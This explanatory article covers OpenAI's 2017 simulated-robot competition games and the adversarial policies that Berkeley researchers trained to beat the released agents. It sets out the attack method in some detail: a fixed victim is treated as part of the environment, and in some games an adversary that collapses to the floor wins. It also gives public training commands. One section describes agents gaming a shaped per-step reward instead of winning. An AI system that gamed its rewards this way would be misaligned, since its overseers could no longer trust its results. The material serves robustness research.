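# OpenAI's multi-agent competition games and the adversarial policies trained against their agents

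## What are the games, and how were their agents trained?

OpenAI's multi-agent competition games are four contests between two simulated robots: Run to Goal, You Shall Not Pass, Sumo, and Kick and Defend. OpenAI released them in 2017 with trained agents to play them. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes the games and how the agents were trained. Bansal and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2018. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) later used the agents as the victims of their attack in *Adversarial Policies*.

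### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. In OpenAI's introductory tutorial, *Part 1*, an agent receives an observation of its environment at each step and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number rating the current state of the environment. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the average total reward per episode.

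A second player complicates this, because the best policy depends on what the other player does. In principle, one could look for the policy that does best on average against every possible opponent, but Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, point out that nobody can compute that average outside toy problems. Researchers usually use self-play instead, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. Researchers used self-play for checkers more than half a century ago and later for backgammon, and DeepMind used it in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go.

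Bansal and colleagues pointed out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent normally learns complex behavior only in a complex environment, which somebody has to build. Go requires complex strategies despite its very simple rules, because most of the difficulty comes from the other player. Self-play should also keep the difficulty about right, since an opponent of the agent's own strength is neither hopeless nor trivial to play against. OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017), published a few months earlier, called this a "natural curriculum". Bansal and colleagues asked whether the argument would carry over from board games to the control of a body, where an agent needs balance and dexterity before it can have any strategy.

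### The bodies and the rules

The games run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics simulator for jointed bodies that touch things. It was commercial software in 2017. Google DeepMind bought it and made it free in October 2021, then opened the source code in May 2022, according to the company's *Overview* of the simulator.

Each player has one of two bodies, an ant or a humanoid. The ant is a four-legged robot with 12 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and 8 joints that the policy can drive. The humanoid has 23 degrees of freedom and 17 driven joints. At every step the policy outputs a command for each driven joint, so the humanoid's policy chooses 17 numbers at once, and most choices make the robot fall.

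The policies take physical measurements as input, not camera images. An ant's policy receives the angles and velocities of its joints, the contact forces on its body, and the opponent's relative position and joint angles. A humanoid's policy also receives its body's inertia, velocity and actuator forces. Sumo adds the orientation of the player's torso, both players' distances from the edge of the ring and the time remaining. Kick and Defend adds the ball's position relative to the player, the goal and the two goalposts. Bansal and colleagues deliberately withheld the complete state of the world so that the observations would be closer to what a real robot could sense.

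The rules are short:

- **Run to Goal.** The players start face to face, each with a goal behind the other. The first to reach its goal wins.
- **You Shall Not Pass.** The world is the same, but only one player, the runner, has a goal to reach. The other, the blocker, has to stop it and stay on its feet.
- **Sumo.** On a round arena, each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring. If a player falls before its opponent has touched it, the original rules count a tie, as Gleave and colleagues note.
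- **Kick and Defend.** This is a penalty shootout. The kicker has to put a ball through a goal 6 units wide. The goalkeeper has to stay within 3 units of the goal, and leaving that area ends the game.

At the end of the episode, the players receive these payoffs:

| Game | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | One player arrives first | Winner +1000, loser -1000 |
| Run to Goal | Nobody arrives | -1000 each |
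| You Shall Not Pass | Runner reaches the goal | Runner +1000, blocker -1000 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner stopped, blocker standing | Blocker +1000, runner -1000 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner stopped, blocker fallen | Blocker 0, runner -1000 |
| Sumo | One player falls or leaves the ring | Winner +1000, loser -1000 |
| Sumo | Draw | -1000 each |
| Kick and Defend | Goal scored | Kicker +1000, goalkeeper -1000 |
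| Kick and Defend | Goal defended | Goalkeeper +1000, kicker -1000 |
| Kick and Defend | Goalkeeper leaves its area | Goalkeeper -1000 |

A successful goalkeeper earns an extra +500 if it touched the ball and another +500 if it is still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses because they made the goalkeeping look more realistic.

The original rewards are not quite zero-sum, although later papers usually describe the games that way. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. But if the blocker in You Shall Not Pass brings the runner down, falls over too, and time runs out, the runner gets -1000 and the blocker 0, for a total of -1000. If a goalkeeper touches the ball, keeps it out and stays upright, it gets 1000 + 500 + 500 = 2000 and the kicker gets -1000, for a total of +1000. These departures affect what the agents have reason to learn. A draw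 in Sumo is penalized as heavily as a defeat, so a wrestler with any chance of winning has nothing to gain from stalling. A blocker that stops the runner but falls over misses out on 1000 points, so it has a strong reason to learn to block on its feet.

### The learning algorithm

Bansal and colleagues trained every agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had published a few months before. PPO belongs to the policy gradient family. The agent plays many episodes, and the algorithm then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The trouble with simpler versions is that several rounds of adjustment on the same batch of games can wreck a policy that was working. PPO limits how far the policy has reason to move by maximizing

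$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(l_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(l_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $l_t$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, or how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that situation. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value used for these games, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not increase the formula's value any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and -0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

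Training then ran in rounds. In each round, parallel workers played games until they had collected 409,600 steps, and PPO went over that batch several times in portions of 5,120. In Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, the policy was a plain feedforward network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Such networks did poorly in early experiments on Sumo and Kick and Defend, so Bansal and colleagues used an LSTM for those games, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. In games where the two players have different roles, each role had its own policy. Gleave and colleagues put the total for the agents they later attacked at between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. At 409,600 steps a round, that is very roughly 1,700 to 3,300 rounds.

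### Learning to stand before learning to win

Agents receive the payoffs in the table only at the end of an episode, and an untrained humanoid will almost never win an episode by moving at random. A kicker, for instance, has to walk to the ball and send it past a goalkeeper before it receives a positive payoff. In these experiments, agents trained on the final payoff alone did not start learning.

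The remedy was a temporary second reward, paid at every step for basic motor skills. In Sumo it consisted of a bonus for being upright, minus the distance from the center of the ring and small costs for effort and impact. The runner's version rewarded forward speed and closeness to the goal, and the kicker's version also took in the distances from kicker to ball and from ball to goal. Bansal and colleagues adapted these terms from earlier work on walking robots and did not tune their weights. The reward at step $t$ was

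$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathbb{I}[t = T]\,R$$

where $s_t$ is the per-step reward, $R$ is the payoff from the table, and $\mathbb{I}[t = T]$ equals 1 at the final step and 0 before it. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell in a straight line to 0 over the first 500 iterations, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. Halfway down, at $\alpha = 0.5$, an agent earned half the per-step reward throughout and half the payoff at the end. After that phase, which typically took 10 to 15 percent of training, only the result of the match counted.

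To test whether the hand-written reward had taught the skills and competition had added little, Bansal and colleagues trained a second set of agents that received the full per-step reward throughout training, plus the match reward. They pitted these against the normally trained agents, whose per-step reward had faded, in Sumo and Kick and Defend, with 800 games at each of several points in training. The normally trained agents won by a clear margin. The others had learned to collect the per-step reward rather than to win: the wrestlers stood and drifted toward the center of the ring, the goalkeeper stayed upright without defending, and the kicker carried the ball toward the goal with its body instead of kicking it. This is unsurprising, because a humanoid got +5 per step for being upright, so 200 steps of standing earned 1,000 points before penalties, as much as winning the match.

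### Which opponent to train against

In Run to Goal with ants, training against randomly chosen older versions of the opponent was much more stable than training against the latest version, which is the obvious form of self-play. When agents trained against the latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Older versions likely made training more stable in part because they don't change once stored. Hernandez and colleagues observe that against fixed opponents the learner faces a stationary problem, as most reinforcement learning algorithms assume, although the mix of opponents still shifts as more versions are stored.

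Bansal and colleagues drew each opponent's version from $\text{Uniform}(\delta v, v)$, where $v$ is the number of the latest iteration, so $\delta$ sets how old an opponent can be. With $v = 4000$, a $\delta$ of 0.5 allows any version from 2,000 onward, $\delta = 1$ allows only the newest, and $\delta = 0$ allows the whole history. They trained Sumo agents with four values of $\delta$ and played them against each other. Each pairing's win rate is an average over 30 checkpoints, taken every 100 iterations after the first 3,000, with 800 games per checkpoint. The table shows each value's average against the other three; draws account for the remainder.

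| $\delta$ | Humanoid: wins | Humanoid: losses | Ant: wins | Ant: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (latest only) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.0 (whole history) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

For humanoids, the amount of the opponent's history used in training made a very large difference, and an intermediate amount worked best. Sampling from the whole history was hardly better than using only the latest opponent, and by loss rate it was marginally worse. For ants, the whole history worked best. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still enough of an obstacle to be worth practicing against, whereas a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing. That seems plausible, but they did not test it separately. The "natural curriculum"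 therefore needed a fair amount of setting up, and the best setup depended on the agent's body.

### What the agents learned

Ants in Run to Goal learned to block, to brace themselves and to topple the opponent with their legs. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker learned to raise a hand, and the runner eventually learned to duck under it. Humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged and its opponent stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball, apparently as a feint, and goalkeepers followed the kicker's movements and blocked with their hands and legs. The reward had no term for ducking or feinting, so the games are fairly convincing evidence that simple rules and an improving opponent can produce complex skill. Much of this evidence is video, though, and different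 random seeds often produced different behavior.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a skill carried over to another task. They took a humanoid trained in Sumo, removed the opponent, filled the opponent's part of the observation with zeros, and hit the humanoid with gusts of simulated wind. After 50 steps without wind, a gust came every 50 steps, and each gust faded by a tenth per step. They compared it with a humanoid that had the same type of network but had learned only to walk. Over 200 episodes of at most 500 steps, the Sumo agent lasted an average of 372 steps at force 200, and the walker lasted 179. At force 600, the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95.

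The Sumo agent was sturdier at every wind strength, but its advantage was much smaller in strong wind, and its results varied widely between episodes (a standard deviation of 146 steps at force 200). OpenAI's announcement, *Competitive Self Play*, overstates the gap by saying that agents trained to walk fall over immediately. It is also unclear how much competition itself contributed, because the Sumo agent, unlike the walker, was trained to stay upright while being shoved.

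### Overfitting to the training opponents

Bansal and colleagues found that their agents could be brittle in two ways. First, the agents could depend too much on the setup they trained in. A kicker that always trained with the ball in one place learned to kick it only from there. But when the positions of the ball and players were fully random from the start of training, the agents never learned to kick. The researchers therefore began with a small amount of randomness and increased it gradually during training, and they report that this worked in all the games.

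The second problem, and the more important one for what came later, was that agents adapted too closely to their opponents. After very long training, they did well against the kind of opponent they had practiced with but failed against others, even ones that differed only in the random seed of their training run. Win rates swung up and down during training as each player adapted to the other's latest habits. OpenAI's announcement described policies "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents". The problem isn't limited to these robots. Hernandez and colleagues later ran several self-play schemes with PPO on a simple game and saw policies moving in cycles. If strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that beats its past selves won't necessarily beat other opponents.

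As a fix, Bansal and colleagues proposed training several policies at once and drawing each opponent at random from the whole pool, including past versions. To test this, they trained a pool of three Sumo policies and, separately, three policies that each played only against themselves. They chose the best of each group by its training reward and had the two play 800 games at successive stages of training. The humanoid from the pool did significantly better. The pool made little difference for ants, perhaps because separate training runs produced similar behavior anyway.

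The released agents may not have been trained with the full fix, since Gleave and colleagues describe the ones they used as trained in pairs, each against randomly chosen old versions of the other. The test of the fix was also mild, because both sides were trained through self-play and were trying to win at Sumo in the ordinary way. None of these experiments included an opponent trained solely to find a particular agent's weaknesses.

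## How does an opponent that falls over beat them?

Gleave and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained each opponent solely to beat one particular agent. They call such an opponent an adversarial policy, or an adversary. They chose each victim from the "agent zoo", the agents OpenAI had released with the games. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary plays the blocker. It falls to the floor and never gets up, yet the runner fails to reach the finish line in 86 percent of games.

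### What the attacker can do

Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents changed the agent's input directly, usually by adding small amounts of noise to an image. Attackers rarely have that kind of access. For example, other drivers can influence what an autonomous car's camera records, but they can't alter arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*). In the new threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do), the attacker controls only the opponent's body. The victim observes the opponent's position, so the attacker can influence the victim's observations, but only by moving that body.

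The attacker can play against the victim any number of times but cannot inspect the victim's network weights. The victim's policy stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. If a product kept learning, an attacker could buy a copy and periodically reset it to its factory state.

Fixing the victim makes the problem much simpler. In the two-player game, let $s$ be the state of the world, and let $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$ be the actions of the adversary and the victim. The function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $R_\alpha$ is the adversary's reward. Both depend on what both players do. But a fixed victim only ever draws its action from the same distribution, $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

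$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

This leaves a single-player problem. For the adversary, the runner is another moving object, like the ball in Kick and Defend. The adversary needs a policy that maximizes $\sum_t \gamma^t R'_\alpha$, its total reward with later rewards discounted slightly ($\gamma = 0.99$). It doesn't know $T_\alpha$, because $T_\alpha$ depends on the victim's hidden policy, so it has to learn by trial and error. But its opponent doesn't keep changing, which was a large part of the difficulty in training the original agents.

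### Training the adversaries

Gleave and colleagues trained the adversaries with PPO, the same standard algorithm that had trained the victims. The only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. They left out the early reward for standing and walking that the original agents had needed. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, between 1.5 and 3 percent of the victims' training, which took about 8 hours on 4 processor cores. The total computation was greater, since they also tried 100 random combinations of PPO settings on two of the games.

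The researchers trained five adversaries per victim from different random seeds, kept the best, and measured its win rate over 1,000 games. Chance moves a win rate measured this way by about 3 percentage points at most either way, but they picked the best of five, so a typical training run would do somewhat worse. For comparison, the same victims played against normal opponents (zoo agents trained to play the game as intended), a policy that moved at random, and one that applied no force to its joints. They skipped Run to Goal because its setup is so similar to You Shall Not Pass.

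### Results by game

The results were strongest in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary won 86 percent of games and the normal blocker won 47 percent. (Some figures differ by a point in the team's slides, which give the normal blocker 48 percent; this report follows the paper's main results in those cases.) The random and motionless blockers each won less than 1 percent. However, the zoo contains only one runner for this game, so the project's best-known result comes from a single victim.

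In Kick and Defend, the adversary plays goalkeeper. It never stands up in this game either, and Gleave reports that it doesn't touch the victim in either game. In the example in Gleave and colleagues' slides, it won 93 percent of games, a smaller improvement over the normal goalkeeper, which won 80 percent. The random and motionless goalkeepers won 30 to 50 percent in this game, presumably because the kickers often fail to score even when the goalkeeper isn't trying to stop them.

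A wrestler that falls in Sumo loses at once, so the humanoid adversary learned to kneel stably at the center of the ring instead of lying down. It won 88 percent of games against the first victim, which kept falling over as it tried to tackle it. Against the other two victims it won 62 and 45 percent, less than the best normal opponent won against each (71 percent against the second victim). Kneeling looks more like a legitimate tactic than flailing on the floor does, so Sumo is weaker evidence that the adversary wins by confusing its victim. When the wrestlers had ant bodies, the attack mostly failed, and no adversary won more than 12 percent of games.

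An independent replication, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found a similar pattern with somewhat lower numbers. Its adversary won 71 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass. In humanoid Sumo the three adversaries won 70, 12 and 36 percent, and in ant Sumo none succeeded. In Kick and Defend, each kicker faced an adversary trained to beat it. One kicker's win rate fell from about 58 to 38 percent and another's from about 38 to 18, while the third did no worse than usual. Many of the kickers' losses occurred because time ran out before they kicked the ball.

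### Hiding the opponent from the victim

An adversary on the floor might still win by getting in the way. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" victim. It has the same policy as the original, but its input for the opponent's position is fixed at a value from a typical start of a game. They did not retrain either side. If the adversary were winning as a physical obstacle, the masked runner should do worse, because it could no longer see the adversary to steer around it.

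The table shows how often the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Normal victim | 47% | 86% |
| Masked victim | 78% | 1% |

Masking the opponent's position hurt the runner against a normal blocker, because the runner could no longer dodge, but it raised the runner's win rate against the adversary from 14 to 99 percent. This is the best evidence that the adversary wins through what the victim observes, and in this game it is very strong. The replication got nearly the same result, with the masked runner winning 99 percent of its games against the adversary.

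The evidence from the other games is less certain. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in them, but the replicators found that their own masked victims did badly against nearly every opponent. They attribute this to how they masked the opponent's position, which the victim receives relative to its own body. They froze that relative position, so the opponent seemed to move with the victim. They say the original masking updated it as the victim moved, so the opponent seemed to stay in one place. That would explain the difference, but they did not test that version.

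Masking is also not much of a defense. The masked runner loses to a competent blocker, and nobody in this experiment trained a new adversary against it. Gleave and colleagues conclude more generally that an ideal reasoner never does worse for having more information, but these policies do, because every extra observation the opponent can influence gives the opponent another way to disrupt them.

### Were the victims just unused to fallen opponents?

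A neural network often behaves badly on inputs unlike those it trained on, so perhaps any sufficiently odd opponent would have won. The rules give some reason to suspect this, because Gleave and colleagues did not score the games as Bansal and colleagues had:

| Situation | Original rules | Rules in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo: a player falls before its opponent touches it | Draw, -1000 each | The player still standing wins |
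| You Shall Not Pass: runner stopped, blocker on the floor | Blocker 0, runner -1000 | Blocker wins |

The new rules give an adversary full credit for wins that the original rules did not reward, but they don't exaggerate how badly the victim does. Under the original payoffs, the runner lost 1,000 points whenever it failed to arrive, so its average would fall from +60 points a game against the normal blocker to -720 against the adversary. Sumo's original rules likewise penalized a draw as heavily as a defeat.

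The original rules may have mattered more during the victims' own training. Blockers had good reason to finish on their feet, and a Sumo match ended as soon as someone fell, so the victims may seldom have met an opponent that lay on the ground and kept moving. This is inferred from the payoffs, and neither team measured it. But untrained humanoids can't stand, so there must have been many fallen opponents early in training.

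Gleave and colleagues answer this kind of objection with two simple baselines, a random humanoid and a limp one. Both also end up on the floor and behave unlike a trained opponent, yet each won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. So an unfamiliar, fallen opponent is not enough to beat these victims. The adversary must be doing something more specific with its body, which it found by practicing against its victim. The argument is convincing for You Shall Not Pass but less so for Kick and Defend, where the baselines won a third to a half of the time.

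The team also recorded the activations of the victims' networks at each timestep, which are the 128 numbers that the hidden layers computed from the observation. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution made of 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to 20,000 timesteps of activations from games against one normal opponent. The lower the likelihood the model gives to new activations, the more unusual they are. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely. Those from games against the random opponent were only slightly more likely, and those from games against other normal opponents were mostly close in likelihood to the original ones.

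This confirms that the adversary causes unusual activations in the victim's network, but they can't fully explain why it wins. The random opponent caused activations almost as unusual and hardly ever won. In humanoid Sumo, even other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those the random opponent produced. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim could use a model of its activations to detect an attack and switch to a cautious policy. In Sumo, a detector fitted to one opponent would probably flag other normal opponents too.

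The researchers also plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that similar points tend to sit close together. For one Kick and Defend victim, the activations from games against the adversary, the random policy and a normal opponent fell in clearly separate areas, and those from games against the adversary were the most scattered. The map is mainly illustrative, because its appearance depends on a setting called perplexity, and the researchers tried eight values and kept the one that gave the clearest picture.

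### Does a more complex body make the victim easier to attack?

Image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be similarly easier to beat when the adversary can influence more of the numbers in the victim's observation. In Sumo, the opponent's position takes up 15 of these numbers if it is an ant and 24 if it is a humanoid. The results fit the hypothesis, with adversaries winning at most 12 percent of games with ants and 45 to 88 percent with humanoids.

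But this compares only two bodies, which differ in many other ways. A four-legged ant is hard to tip over, while a humanoid has to balance on two legs, so a bad action that only slows an ant could make a humanoid fall. The ant adversary also has fewer joints. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of observation size.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, came closer to isolating the cause. They used Simple Push, a game in which two players move around a plane and only the defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target. The standard attack found no adversary in the original game. They then added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 meaningless tokens. This gave the players more actions and observations without changing the game's movement or scoring. With the channel, an adversary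 playing defender earned almost twice as much as the self-play defender had, after the same amount of training as its victim. Attacks by the player who doesn't know the target remained weak.

That supports the hypothesis better than the comparison of ants and humanoids does. But Czempin and Gleave also found adversaries in Laser Tag, a small grid game with no such channel, so simple games can be vulnerable too. The attacks there were less reliable, failing against some victims, and took much more training relative to the victim's. Successful adversaries needed just under 15 million timesteps on average against victims trained for 25 million, whereas in the humanoid games 3 percent of the victim's training was enough.

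### Self-play and Nash equilibrium

One might think it obvious that an opponent trained against a fixed policy can beat it. In a zero-sum game, however, there are policies for which this is impossible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. In a zero-sum game, the victim's half of the pair solves

$$\min_{\pi_\nu} \max_{\pi_\alpha} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{adversary's total reward}\right]$$

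The inner maximum is the best result any opponent can get against a given victim, and the outer minimum picks the victim that keeps that result lowest. A policy's exploitability is how far it falls short of this standard. Researchers use self-play partly because it is supposed to bring policies close to an equilibrium, which is why Gleave and colleagues consider their result important.

The agents were clearly not in equilibrium under the rules used. If the runner and the normal blocker had been, no blocker could have won more than 47 percent of games against that runner, but the adversary won 86 percent. In Sumo, both players have the same role, so no opponent should win more than half its games against an equilibrium policy. The second Sumo victim lost 71 percent of its games to another zoo agent, so it was exploitable before anyone attacked it.

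In You Shall Not Pass, the agents had trained on the original payoffs, which are not zero-sum. Under those payoffs, the fallen adversary would get 0 for each success and -1000 for each failure, or about -140 per game. The normal blocker would average between -530 and -60, depending on how often it was still standing when it stopped the runner. So a blocker trained on the original payoffs might have had no reason to switch to the adversary's strategy. The runner is just as vulnerable either way, but the result is less clear evidence that self-play failed at the task it was given.

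To explain why self-play leaves such weaknesses, Gleave and colleagues point to a cycle in the masking results. The adversary beats the normal runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker, which beats the masked runner, which beats the adversary. These four policies therefore can't be ranked from best to worst. Arguments that self-play converges assume such a ranking exists, as it roughly does in human sport, where professional sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs.

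Circles are probably not the only cause. Czempin and Gleave note that self-play reaches an equilibrium if each player eventually learns the best response to the other, but that reinforcement learning may not find that response even in a game with a clear ranking. Training can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, or the network may be unable to represent the best policy. A pair of agents can then settle into a local equilibrium, where each is well adapted to the other but has not faced the strategies that would beat it.

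These weaknesses are hard to find by ordinary testing. The victims did well against a range of normal and random opponents, and Gleave observes that a person watching would not see the adversaries as a serious challenge. Gleave recommends testing safety-critical policies by training an adversary against them. This test gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is. An adversary that wins 86 percent of the time shows that the runner is at least that easy to beat, and a failed attack, as with the ants, may only mean that PPO did not find the right opponent in 20 million steps.

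## What is in the code, what did the fork change, and who uses it now?

Anyone can try this kind of attack, because the games, the agents and the attack's training code are public. They are in three GitHub repositories. OpenAI's `multiagent-competition` has the games and agents. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group that publishes code as HumanCompatibleAI, has a modified copy under the same name and a separate repository, `adversarial-policies`, with the training code by Gleave and colleagues.

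### OpenAI's repository

The repository's README is titled *Competitive Multi-Agent Environments* (OpenAI, 2017). The games are in a Python package called `gym_compete`, and the trained agents are in a folder called `agent-zoo`. To watch the agents play, users can run `bash demo_tasks.sh all` for every game or, for example, `bash demo_tasks.sh sumo-ants` for Sumo with ants. The script accepts six game names because Run to Goal and Sumo each come with both bodies. The agent counts below are from Gleave and colleagues, who left out Run to Goal.

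| Name in the demo script | Body | Policy network | Zoo agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run-to-goal-ants` | Ant | Feedforward | Not counted |
| `run-to-goal-humans` | Humanoid | Feedforward | Not counted |
| `you-shall-not-pass` | Humanoid | Feedforward | 1 runner, 1 blocker |
| `sumo-ants` | Ant | LSTM | 4 |
| `sumo-humans` | Humanoid | LSTM | 3 |
| `kick-and-defend` | Humanoid | LSTM | 3 kickers, 3 goalkeepers |

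The README has no instructions for training, so anyone who wants to retrain the agents has to supply their own version of PPO. OpenAI labels the repository an archive and expects no updates. The repository last changed in April 2023, and GitHub users had made 153 copies of it by April 2025.

OpenAI tested the code with these versions:

| Software | Version | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6 | Programming language |
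| Gym | 0.9.1 | Common interface between agents and environments |
| MuJoCo | 1.31 | Physics simulation |
| mujoco-py | 0.5.7 | Lets Python programs control MuJoCo |
| TensorFlow | 1.1.0 | Runs the neural networks |
| NumPy | 1.12.1 | Arithmetic on arrays |

### CHAI's fork

A fork is a copy of a repository that its new owner can change independently. The fork's README repeats OpenAI's, including the title (*Competitive Multi-Agent Environments*), the archive notice and the installation steps. The clearest evidence of what CHAI changed comes from HumanCompatibleAI's *better-adversarial-defenses*, a later CHAI project that uses the fork.

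The fork is packaged differently from OpenAI's repository. OpenAI's instructions are to install the package from the `gym-compete` subfolder. The later project installs the fork from the top folder, with `pip install -e multiagent-competition`, so the steps in the fork's own README are probably out of date. In the fork, `policy.py`, which defines the agents' networks, is inside the `gym_compete` package, so another program can import the games and the networks from the same place. Both repositories include saved weights.

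Gleave and colleagues changed the Sumo rule on untouched falls, but they don't specify whether they did so in the fork or in their attack code, and the fork's README doesn't mention the change. Anyone comparing new Sumo results with theirs should check which rule their own copy of the code uses.

### Training an adversary with aprl

The attack code is a Python package called `aprl`. Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings*, an undated rerun of the experiments published by a company that makes tools for tracking machine learning experiments, trains an adversary for Sumo with ants using this command:

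```
python -m aprl.train with env_name=multicomp/SumoAnts-v0 paper
```

`python -m aprl.train` starts the training program, and `with` introduces the settings. `env_name` selects the game. In its value, `multicomp` is the name CHAI's code uses for this family of games, `SumoAnts` is the game and body, and `v0` is the version number. `paper` loads the settings from the published experiments.

With those settings, 8 copies of the game run in parallel for 2,048 timesteps each, which gives a batch of 16,384 timesteps. PPO splits the batch into 4 portions and goes over it 4 times, so it updates the adversary's network 16 times per batch. Training for 20 million timesteps takes about 1,220 batches and 19,500 updates. Bansal and colleagues used batches 25 times as large and ran the updates on 4 graphics processors. Gleave and colleagues ran their random search for settings only on Kick and Defend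 and humanoid Sumo, not on You Shall Not Pass, where they got their best-known result.

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the independent replication, includes pseudocode for making the fixed victim part of the environment. A wrapper around the two-player game gets the victim's action by passing the current observation to the victim's policy. It then passes both players' actions to the game and returns only the adversary's observation and reward. In principle, any standard implementation of PPO should therefore be able to train the adversary.

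Gleave and colleagues label the agents by role and random seed. `ZooV1` is a zoo agent playing the victim (the runner or a kicker), and `ZooO1` is a zoo agent playing its opponent. Sumo has only one role, so the label there is `Zoo1`. `Adv1` is the best adversary trained against victim 1. An extra letter marks a modified victim. `ZooMV1` is the masked runner, `ZooSV1` is a runner trained further against only an adversary, and `ZooDV1` is a runner trained further against both an adversary and the normal blocker.

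### The size of the networks

The two papers give different sizes for the agents' networks. Bansal and colleagues describe feedforward policies with two hidden layers of 128 units. When Gleave and colleagues recorded the released agents' activations, they got two vectors of 64 numbers, which they joined into one vector of 128 for analysis. The class in `policy.py` that builds a feedforward network takes the layer sizes as an argument, so the same code can build either size.

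The recordings are better evidence about the released agents because they come from running those networks. So the released runner probably has 64 units per layer, with 4,096 connections between its hidden layers instead of 16,384. Anyone rebuilding the network needs the right size, because the saved weights won't fit any other. The size of the LSTM agents is less certain. Bansal and colleagues describe them as having one ordinary hidden layer of 128 units followed by an LSTM of 128, which doesn't match two vectors of 64. Gleave and colleagues give a single description for all the games.

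### What happened when others reran the attack

The Weights & Biases rerun used CHAI's own code. In Sumo, the adversary did better with humanoid bodies than with ants, as in the original results. It also did better in Kick and Defend than in You Shall Not Pass. However, the comparison is based on training curves from runs that may not have reached the full 20 million timesteps when the company published it. The rerun is good evidence that an outsider could get the code working, but weak evidence for the exact win rates.

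The independent replication is a stronger test because it got similar results with a newer library, Stable Baselines3, and the original PPO settings. Some of its figures are inconsistent: for example, the masked runner's win rate against the normal blocker is 19.3 percent in the text and 25.1 percent in the table.

CHAI's later project, on a defense for the runner in You Shall Not Pass, required training the two players alternately. The team chose RLlib, a reinforcement learning library that supports multiple agents, but could not replicate the earlier results with it, even after a separate search for good settings. They did not identify the cause.

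They worked around this by using both libraries. RLlib plays the games and saves the data to a file, then sends the file's name to a separate server running Stable Baselines, the library that Gleave and colleagues had used. The server updates the policy and returns the new weights. The two halves need separate Python environments because one uses TensorFlow 1 and the other TensorFlow 2. The code connecting them is in a folder called `frankenstein`. The team also had to patch Ray, which includes RLlib, and repeatedly restart training from saved checkpoints to get around a memory leak.

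The failure with RLlib doesn't cast much doubt on the attack, since the independent replication found adversaries with newly written training code. But both successful reruns used Stable Baselines or its successor. Implementations of PPO can differ in their details, and the attack may be sensitive to some of them, so a failed attack with a different library is poor evidence that a victim is robust.

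### Running the games today

The main obstacle is OpenAI's *mujoco-py* (2016), which last changed in December 2023. OpenAI seems to have archived it in May 2026, since an index of repositories listed it as active on May 10 and as archived on May 30. The current way to control MuJoCo from Python is a different package, Google DeepMind's *mujoco 4.0.1* (2026), which came out in November and needs Python 3.11 or later. OpenAI tested the games with Python 3.6, so anyone following its list of versions has to keep a separate, old installation.

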